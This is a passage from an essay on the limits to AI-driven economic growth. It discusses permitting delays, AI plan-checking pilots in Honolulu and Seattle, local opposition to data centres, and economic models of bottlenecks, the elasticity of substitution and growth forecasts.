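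Fukuyama says the obstacles to improving a water system are the people who would lose from it. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear that automation will take their jobs, and business owners don't want the streets torn up for new pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but it would have no way of overcoming them.

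He is right that a better pipe design wouldn't help. But he also says the city lacks a plan for putting the system in place, and making plans is what intelligence is for. Suppose a water system would be worth $60 million to residents after construction costs, and would cost the water workers, the business owners and the legal resellers $10 million each (these figures are invented). The city could pay each group $15 million and leave residents $15 million better off. An AI could estimate who would lose what, design the payments and explain them to everyone affected. In Sialkot, a payment of about a month's earnings was enough to get more firms to use the new die.

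Bargains can still fail when everyone involved is clever. If each of the three groups can block the project and demands $25 million, the demands total $75 million and the deal collapses. Each group has a reason to exaggerate because only its members know the least they would accept. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy when the buyer and seller both keep such information private and a deal might or might not benefit both. The proof assumes perfectly rational bargainers, so greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem. The workers would also have to trust the city to keep paying them after the pipes were laid.

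Phnom Penh, Cambodia, overcame obstacles like these. When Ek Sonn Chan took over its water authority in 1993, about 72% of the water was lost to leaks and theft. By 2008, about 6% was. He installed meters and cut off powerful customers who refused to pay, and by his own account a general once pointed a gun at him. His success suggests that good management can achieve more than Fukuyama allows. But he also had political backing, legal independence and foreign money, and the work took about 15 years. An AI adviser could have supplied much of the management but not the political backing.

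### How long permission takes

The table gives typical waits for permission in the United States. The figures for environmental reviews come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), and those for housing permits from the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Post-Entitlement Permitting in San Francisco* (2026). The figure for the electricity grid comes from *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025).

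| Permission | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Full federal environmental review, finished in 2024 | 2.2 years |
| Shorter federal review of a transport project, 2021 to 2023 | 9.6 months |
| Housing permit in San Francisco | 280 days |
| Housing permit in Austin, Texas | 91 days |
| Grid connection for a power plant, from request to operation, 2024 | 55 months |

About 99% of federal environmental reviews take one of the shorter forms. The comparison between the two cities is also rough. San Francisco's figure includes planning approval for some older applications. Permits that builders requested and received there between January 2024 and August 2025 took a median of 114 days, though this leaves out slow applications still waiting. Austin is fast for a house but probably not for a block of flats, because projects with more than four homes also need approval for a site plan, which takes 465 days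 on average.

In England, councils are supposed to decide on large developments within 13 weeks, or 16 if the project needs an environmental assessment. Most of these decisions take longer, because councils and developers agree to extend the deadline.

Waiting periods required by law explain little of the American delay. Until 2025, federal rules gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft environmental review and made agencies wait at least 30 days between the final version and their decision. These minimums add up to 75 days, but the median time from the start of a review to the decision was 2.5 years in 2021 to 2024.

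The rest includes research, writing, disagreements between agencies, and pauses the applicant may have requested. The Council on Environmental Quality has no consistent record of how long each took. Some of the research can't be hurried. For example, a survey of nesting birds has to wait until the birds nest. Even so, the median time for a full review fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, before AI could have made much difference.

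In San Francisco, the city's reviewers seem to account for only part of the wait. Among the permits that took a median of 114 days, each department held an application for a median of 30 days or less, and the departments usually review it at the same time. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst suspects that applicants spend much of the remaining time revising their plans, but the city doesn't track this. Applications also wait in queues, and in one case the fire department took a combined 55 days to begin its reviews after receiving the plans. AI could reduce both delays by correcting applicants' drawings and clearing the reviewers' backlog.

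Grid connections have become much slower. The typical wait, including construction of the plant, was 22 months for plants finished in 2008 and exceeded five years by 2025 in the regions with data, according to the American Public Power Association. Many requests are speculative. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they had asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was operating.

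Grid operators have begun using AI to speed up their studies of connection requests. But if AI also makes it almost free to prepare a request, developers may submit many more of them. The higher deposits that regulators recently introduced could discourage this better than faster analysis could.

### Permit offices that use AI

Honolulu reports some of the best results so far. It uses software called CivCheck to flag missing information in building plans before a human reviews them. For buildings with one or two homes, the average processing time fell from 73 days to 32.5, and the number of review rounds fell from 3.4 to 1.4, according to Business Report's *Cities are turning to AI to speed the housing permit process*. These are the city's own before-and-after figures. The software may not account for all of the improvement, because Honolulu was also training staff and improving its communication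 with applicants, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Could AI Make City Planning More Efficient*.

Seattle tested the same software on past and current applications in 2025. In 29 applications, city staff had found 90 problems at the first check for completeness. The software was set up to look for 55 of them and found 48, or 87%. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* estimates how much time applicants would have saved by fixing such problems before applying.

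| Stage | Actual median | With the checks tested | With much broader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for completeness | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Detailed review of the design | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

The broader checks would cut the total from about 216 days to 125, though adding medians gives only an approximate total. This saving is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes that applicants fix everything the software finds. The detailed review improves less because about six teams work on each application in parallel, so a round gets shorter only if the slowest team finishes sooner.

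The software also lacked the discretion of a human official. It requested a land survey in four cases where staff had decided none was necessary. One of these projects was on a steep site, but all the work was inside an existing basement.

U.S. federal agencies are trying AI on environmental reviews, but the estimated savings are still small. In a test described by the Department of Energy, 19 experts judged that AI agents could cut the time for drafting sections of a full review by up to about 15%. A typical review takes 26 months, and drafting is only part of that, so the saving would be less than four months. More capable AI could presumably save most of the drafting time, but not the time for fieldwork or public comment.

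A faster review may also be easier to challenge in court. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit as other agencies. Speed may not have caused the lawsuits, since logging in public forests attracts opponents however long the review takes. But an agency gains little if it saves six months of writing and then spends two years in court. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warns in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* that opponents may cite an agency's reliance on AI in their case. Opponents can also use AI to write their objections.

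### When the answer is no

In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to stop a small data centre and restore the original plan for a public park on the site, less than two weeks after the project became public. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that more than 300 people came to a room built for 80. The council refused so quickly that there was almost no delay for AI to shorten.

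By October 2026, more than 300 American cities, towns and counties had banned or paused the construction of data centres. Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites the news site Heatmap, which counted at least $260 billion of projects that developers had cancelled that year after sustained local opposition, about half of it from July to September. For the same three months, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimates only $64 billion. Some of these projects may reappear elsewhere. Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend over $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, so the opposition hasn't stopped the boom.

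Some of the objections are about money, and companies can bargain over those. Meta agreed to pay for electricity for a Louisiana data centre on terms that the local utility says will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). A better negotiator might find more such deals, but would have less to offer people who simply want a park.

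Texas had welcomed data centres until its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of them on 3 August 2026. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals for large data centres to start drawing power the same day. It also paused its first joint study of large electricity users. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

The environmental permits resumed in mid-November. But as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The law firm Pillsbury says regulators let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit. Both accounts may be right, since ERCOT could process an application without letting the data centre switch on.

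AI could have speeded up the technical part of the audit, which was to work out which projects were serious and what the grid could carry. More than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, had asked for over 474 gigawatts, five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. But the audit also covered water, tax breaks and the effects on nearby communities. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by 3 December to let the state publish their answers to the audit. By then Abbott had lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data centres as soon as she took office. Developers would still have had to wait for her decision, however well an AI had modelled the grid.

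### Regulation and the largest industries

The economist Eli Dourado argued in 2023 that a new technology can raise living standards a great deal only if it improves the industries where people spend most of their money, such as housing, health care, energy and transport. He thinks regulation holds these industries back more than a lack of technology does. If so, AI could transform software and entertainment while leaving most of the economy much as it was.

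Evidence from construction only partly supports this. D'Amico and colleagues found a gap in revenue per worker between areas with strict and lax land-use rules, but it is small compared with the effect of half a century of stagnation, although strict rules also raise prices by limiting how many homes people can build. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

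New technology can also remove the reason for a rule. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise. In early 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound and said no sonic boom had reached the ground. That June the president ordered regulators to repeal the ban. A superintelligence that designed quieter data centres or cleaner factories might win approval for projects that people now reject. But the supersonic ban had lasted 52 years, and lobbying probably helped to end it.

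### Emergencies and special zones

Governments can change rules quickly when they want to. In July 2025, San Francisco's mayor proposed repealing a costly set of extra checks for building on steep slopes, and the city's legislators agreed in September. City staff had found that the checks added no safety beyond the state's ordinary rules.

Germany moved faster on a much larger project. It had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In May parliament passed a law that let officials skip the usual environmental assessment for floating terminals and shortened the time for public objections. The first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven that December, after about 200 days of construction. Germany also saved time by leasing a ship to process the gas instead of building a full plant on land. Environmental groups objected that the ship would release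 chlorine into the sea near a protected coast, but they had less time and fewer legal means to stop it.

China made Shenzhen a special economic zone in 1980, when the area had roughly 300,000 people. By 2010 it had more than 10 million. The zone let in foreign investors and tried out markets for land and labour that were still illegal elsewhere in China. Many of the migrants who built the city had no right to settle there permanently, and safety rules were often weak or ignored. In 1993 a fire at a Shenzhen toy factory with barred windows and blocked exits killed 87 workers.

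If a neighbour's industry were doubling every year, the government of a country with abundant AI might treat its own slow permits as an emergency. It might also set up one zone with looser rules, which would need the consent of far fewer people than a change in national law. Fast industrial growth could therefore begin in a few places while most cities kept their present rules.

### What review and consent are worth

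Some delays are worth keeping because reviewers catch dangerous mistakes. In 2018 Turkey let owners of illegal buildings register them for a fee without an engineering inspection. Five years later, earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there, many in badly built blocks. It is unclear how many of the collapsed buildings had used the amnesty, but inspections would have given officials a chance to find weak buildings. In Seattle's trial of the CivCheck software, 6.4% of its checks passed something that human reviewers wanted corrected.

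A rough formula for the net value of a review is

net value = p × d × L − c × t

Here p is the chance that a plan has a dangerous flaw, d is the chance that the review finds it, and L is the loss that finding it would prevent. The delay costs c per month and lasts t months. As an invented example, suppose 2% of plans have a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm, the review finds half of these flaws, and each month of delay costs $100,000. The review then prevents an average of $500,000 of harm per plan. It is worth doing if it takes two months, which costs $200,000, but not if it takes six months, which costs $600,000.

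AI would therefore strengthen the case for keeping reviews if it made them faster, but weaken it if it designed safer buildings. If only 0.2% of plans had such a flaw, the review would prevent $50,000 of harm, enough to justify a delay of only two weeks. Officials would first need good evidence that the designs were that safe, and should give little weight to the designer's own assurance.

Consent matters even when a review finds no mistakes. An AI might correctly predict that most residents would accept a new factory, but the residents would still need to be asked, just as an election is still needed when its result can be forecast accurately. People have a right to decide some things for themselves, and they may accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair say in it.

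Public hearings on new housing favour people with free evenings and strong opinions, and those who might move into the homes usually don't attend. AI could explain a proposal to every resident in their own language and summarise thousands of replies for the council within days. The council would still have to weigh the neighbours' objections against the interests of people who don't live there yet.

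## What the limits add up to for the whole economy

People can use AI to write software or translate films even where the council has refused a data centre. If AI makes software and translation nearly free while houses, meals and hip operations cost about as much as before, the gain to the whole economy will depend on how well the cheap things can replace the expensive ones, and on how long the expensive ones stay expensive.

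### A ceiling on output

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which does the cognitive work, and a physical sector, which does the rest. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought, but they count as physical because they need a body in the room. Total output is

Y = [t × P^r + (1 − t) × I^r]^(1/r)

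P is the physical sector's output, I is the intelligence sector's output, and t, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight on P. The exponent r is 1 − 1/elasticity, where the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one sector's output replaces the other's.

If the elasticity is below 1, r is negative. As I grows without limit, I^r then shrinks towards zero, just as 1/I does. That leaves Y = [t × P^r]^(1/r), or

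ceiling on Y = t^(1/r) × P

For example, let t be 0.5 and let P and I both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The table shows how output changes as I grows and P stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the intelligence | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with half the job sped up. The ceilings in the last column differ greatly, but the first tenfold rise in intelligence roughly doubles or triples output in every row. The elasticity therefore matters much less for the early effects of AI than for how much a superintelligence could eventually add. At an elasticity of 0.9, a millionfold rise in intelligence would raise output only about 88-fold, far short of the ceiling.

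The ceiling limits the level of output, so output can still grow fast for quite a long time. A rise to 2.8 times the starting level over 20 years would add more than 5% a year, on top of any other growth. The ceiling also doubles whenever P doubles.

Kording and Marinescu treat P as roughly fixed because other inputs change very slowly compared with AI. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the capital American businesses use grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, a rate at which it doubles in about 20 years.

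P could rise faster than that, though, because office workers whose jobs disappear can take physical ones. In the paper's baseline, 30% of workers start in the physical sector, and moving everyone else there would raise physical output by about 70%. The number of physical workers would more than triple, but output would grow less because they would share the same machines.

In the baseline, wages first rise as AI takes over more intelligence tasks, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. This is a weak basis for predicting wages, since Kording and Marinescu chose some of the weights to illustrate that pattern. With a larger weight on the physical sector, wages rise throughout.

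### A number nobody has measured

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence output for the whole economy. Körding and Marinescu take their value of 0.6 from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The analogy is loose, because a factory's welders count as labour although their work is physical, and its scheduling software counts as capital although it supplies intelligence. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article for general readers, Körding and Marinescu say that everything depends on this number and that economists should measure it.

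Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task replaces another while people and machines keep doing the same tasks as before. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent papers that put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They regard these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks.

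The ceiling also depends heavily on how much of the economy AI can't speed up. Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of only 0.2, another illustrative choice. Jones and Tonetti suppose AI takes over cognitive work that earns a third of national income, which leaves two thirds. The next table uses the same formula and starting values as before.

| Part of the economy that AI doesn't speed up | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 0.9 |
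|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 1.2 | 1.8 | 38 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.8 | 512 |
| One fifth | 2.0 | 11 | about 2 million |

At an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in every office job would make the economy less than a fifth richer. With the lower weight and the higher elasticity, the ceiling is too high to matter. Because the ceiling varies this much, quoting one is of little use without saying which row and column it comes from.

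Indirect evidence suggests that the elasticity is below 1. Kording and Marinescu point out that computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, far less than you might expect from how much the machines improved. They also note that research productivity, the progress made per researcher, falls by 8% to 10% a year. That is weaker evidence, because ideas may be getting harder to find whoever looks for them. The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors made this point in 2017, writing that AI might help the fishermen without changing what is in the pond (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

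A similar elasticity has proved hard to measure. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers' thinking substitutes for computing power. They fitted two versions of the formula, for which a commenter on their forum post, *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, quotes values of −0.10 and 2.58. An elasticity can't be negative in this kind of formula, so the first presumably means no substitution, while the second means there is no ceiling. The commenter suspects that one of the assumptions is wrong, since the estimates fit badly with what the companies spend on people and chips.

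### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold. Better engines or a better computer wouldn't have saved it. Economists use the O-ring as an example of a weak link, a part or task that limits the value of everything else.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applies the idea to computers. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he says that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the people at those desks are not 100 million times more productive. They still have to decide what to calculate, persuade colleagues and wait for deliveries.

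Weak links also change what people spend money on. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that when some industries improve quickly and others hardly at all, the slow ones take a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose a town has 100 workers, with 50 making furniture and 50 nursing, and they produce equal amounts of furniture and nursing care. Then furniture makers become ten times as productive, while each nurse can still look after only as many patients as before. If the townspeople still want equal amounts of the two, about 91 people will work as nurses and 9 as furniture makers, and the town will have 1.8 times as much of both. Further improvements in furniture making would hardly help, because nearly everyone is already a nurse. Construction, where output per worker has barely risen in half a century, holds back the real economy in the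 same way.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, machines gradually take over more tasks, but the tasks that people still do hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti, who summarise the model, add that it allows explosive growth if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that most American productivity growth since 1950 came from handing new tasks to machines. They also estimate that over this period machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, however good those machines became.

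That conclusion depends on dates that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT when each task became automated, a step they themselves describe as heroic. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They also use the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then.

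People may always be needed for some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia or rewiring an old building. If these made up 5% of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by about 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5%. Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

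Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary, and its figures differ between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable after 2100. A critic writing in July quotes 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest case, while the 29 March version gives nearly 10%. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree mostly because economists treat weak links as serious constraints.

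### Half a percentage point a year

Tyler Cowen, the economist whom Amodei credited with raising the sceptical view seriously, expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He calls this "very much a guess" in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025). His estimate was similar in June 2026, when he spoke of growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). An extra half point a year would make people about 16% richer after 30 years than they would otherwise be.

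Cowen starts from the cost disease. Much of the economy already consists of slow, inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise, and he doubts that they will use AI well any time soon. He suggests that sitting in on a university's faculty senate meeting would convince someone from the AI industry of this. As AI makes everything else cheaper, these sectors will take up a larger share of the economy.

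He also expects people to become the bottleneck wherever they work with AI. Most users can't tell how much better a new model is than the last one, so much of its extra intelligence goes to waste. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would approve new drugs no faster. But companies could choose to test only the best of those ideas, so the approved drugs might be better even if their number stayed the same.

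Cowen also argues from history. New technologies such as electricity spread slowly, though he expects AI to spread faster. American growth stayed close to 2% a year through the arrival of railways, cars and computers, and he warns that anyone who can't explain this should be wary of forecasts far from 2%. He adds that market prices showed no sign of a rapid transformation when he was writing in February 2025.

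Steady 2% growth is a good reason for caution. But if Jones and Tonetti are right, growth would also stay steady while machines take over one group of tasks after another, until few tasks remain. Market prices are informative too, although investors could be as wrong about AI as anyone else.

These reasons make it likely that growth will be slower than many AI researchers expect, but they are as consistent with an extra one or two percentage points of growth as with an extra half point.

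### When machines can do everything

Much faster forecasts come from models in which machines can do every task. Output then depends only on the stock of machines, and the economy grows at

growth rate = investment share × output per dollar of capital − depreciation rate

Jones and Tonetti assume that the United States invests 20% of its output, owns $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output and loses 5% of its capital a year to wear. If each dollar of capital kept producing 40 cents a year without any workers, the economy would grow at 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. So full automation alone doesn't bring explosive growth. To grow 30% a year, the country could, for example, invest half its output and get 70 cents a year from each dollar of capital. Running factories day and night, as Binder assumes, would help raise the output from each dollar of capital.

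If AI also does the research, machines keep getting more productive and growth keeps speeding up. Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, found in 2021 that advanced AI could plausibly push world growth above 30% a year in this way, and several later models also allow such explosive growth. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026), the critic Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider possible.

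Kording and Marinescu assume that machines can't profitably replace people in physical work, because robots get cheaper slowly. By one estimate, the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years. A reader of their general article objected that the model leaves out how intelligence could design better robots and better ways to make them.

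Kording and Marinescu answer that if robots learn physical work, economists can rename the two sectors "human" and "machine", and the formula still holds as long as some work needs people. But the ceiling could change a great deal. If only 5% of the economy still needed people, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.6 would be about 89 times today's output, and if none of it did, there would be no ceiling. They think full replacement is unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more expensive.

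The table compares the assumptions behind the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Result | Do machines replace physical labour? | Physical capital | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kording and Marinescu, baseline | Output can't pass a ceiling | No | Fixed | 0.6 |
| Cowen | About 2.5% a year instead of 2% | No explicit assumption | No explicit assumption | None, as he uses no formula |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Gradually | Grows with investment | 0.3 |
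| Jones and Tonetti, pace of the computer industry | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | Much sooner | Grows with investment | 0.3 |
| Binder, everything reinvested | Doubles in 10 or 11 months | Completely | Grows as fast as industry can build it | 0 |

The fastest forecast, Binder's, assumes the lowest elasticity. His fixed recipes allow no substitution between inputs, which should make bottlenecks as severe as possible. He still gets a doubling in less than a year because his economy makes more of every input at once. Likewise, in the formula with P and I, output doubles if both double, whatever the value of r.

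A low elasticity is therefore a reason to expect slow growth only while something essential stays scarce. Robots that can do physical work would matter more to the forecast than a better estimate of the elasticity. But they would have to be available in large numbers, which could take longer than Binder assumes. Körding and Marinescu report that American manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete, about twice the year of on-site work that Binder's construction delay implies.

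### Whether small changes can predict extreme ones

The low ceilings depend on elasticities that economists measured under ordinary conditions. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson objects that the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold in the data, while AI might multiply the supply of thinking thousands or millions of times. Nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range.

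With equal weights and P fixed, doubling I raises output by 36% at an elasticity of 0.6 and by 40% at 0.9. Those increases would be very hard to tell apart from noisy output data alone. But however large I becomes, output can't exceed 2.8 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.6, or 512 times at 0.9.

Davidson has other reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks. Most estimates measure what happens soon after one input grows, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. He cites Charles Jones's 2003 suggestion that people eventually invent methods that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might do this in days instead of decades. The estimates also come from adding more workers, so they don't measure the effect of making workers smarter.

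Davidson concludes that the elasticity in AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, which would let software progress speed up at least 30-fold before computing power held it back. His case rests partly on intuition, as he finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. It also applies mainly to AI research, where scientists can run smaller experiments and write more efficient programs. He says a washing machine factory has much less room for such improvements. His objection therefore casts doubt on the low ceilings estimated for physical industry, but doesn't show that the actual ceilings are high.

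Jones and Tonetti's best reply comes from computers, whose power has already grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Computers' share of business income rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This fits an elasticity below 1, measured over far more than a twofold change.

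The fall in computers' share of income from 4.3% to 3.0% doesn't show that the elasticity is as low as 0.3. Suppose businesses' use of computing has grown a thousandfold relative to the rest of output since 2000 (an invented figure). The fall would then imply an elasticity of about 0.95. Jones and Tonetti can explain the gap, because firms kept finding new tasks for computers, which held up computers' share of income. On this reading, the elasticity is 0.3 when firms put more computing into the same tasks, and higher once they have found new ones.

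So the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Both expect bottlenecks to be severe at first and to weaken as people find new ways of working. They disagree about how long that takes and whether AI can speed it up in industries that have to build machines, not just write programs.

### What the productivity figures show

American productivity has grown unusually fast in recent years, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the improvement to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth since then at 2.7% a year. Official figures reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* show that output per hour was 2.2% higher on average in 2025 than in 2024, and rose by 2.8% between the last quarters of those years.

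Figures for single quarters are a poor guide to the trend in productivity. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, but output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. In March the Bureau (2026) raised the quarterly figure to 5.2% because it had lowered its estimate of hours worked and left its estimate of output unchanged. The same revisions, together with the fourth-quarter figures, raised average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

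AI may explain part of the rise in productivity growth, but probably not all of it. Kording and Marinescu cite a survey of American adults from August and November 2024, in which users of generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. If all the saved time had gone into extra output, AI would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Productivity was growing about 1.2 points a year faster than between 2007 and 2019. AI's real contribution was probably smaller than 0.7 points, since people may overestimate the time they save and don't spend all of it on more work. A Danish study based on official records found that users saved only about 3% of their time.

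These figures stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show the effect of the much more capable AI agents that firms began using in 2026. Measured productivity may also understate the benefits while firms are still reorganising, as the J-curve predicts. But growth of 2% to 3% a year is well below the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts, so the whole economy wasn't yet improving like the computer industry.

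Cowen's half a point would be hard to confirm even if it were right. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity growth in a typical year is one percentage point above or below its average. Statisticians would need about 16 years of data to distinguish an extra half point from chance, and even then they couldn't be sure that AI had caused it. Growth of 10% a year would be obvious within a year or two.
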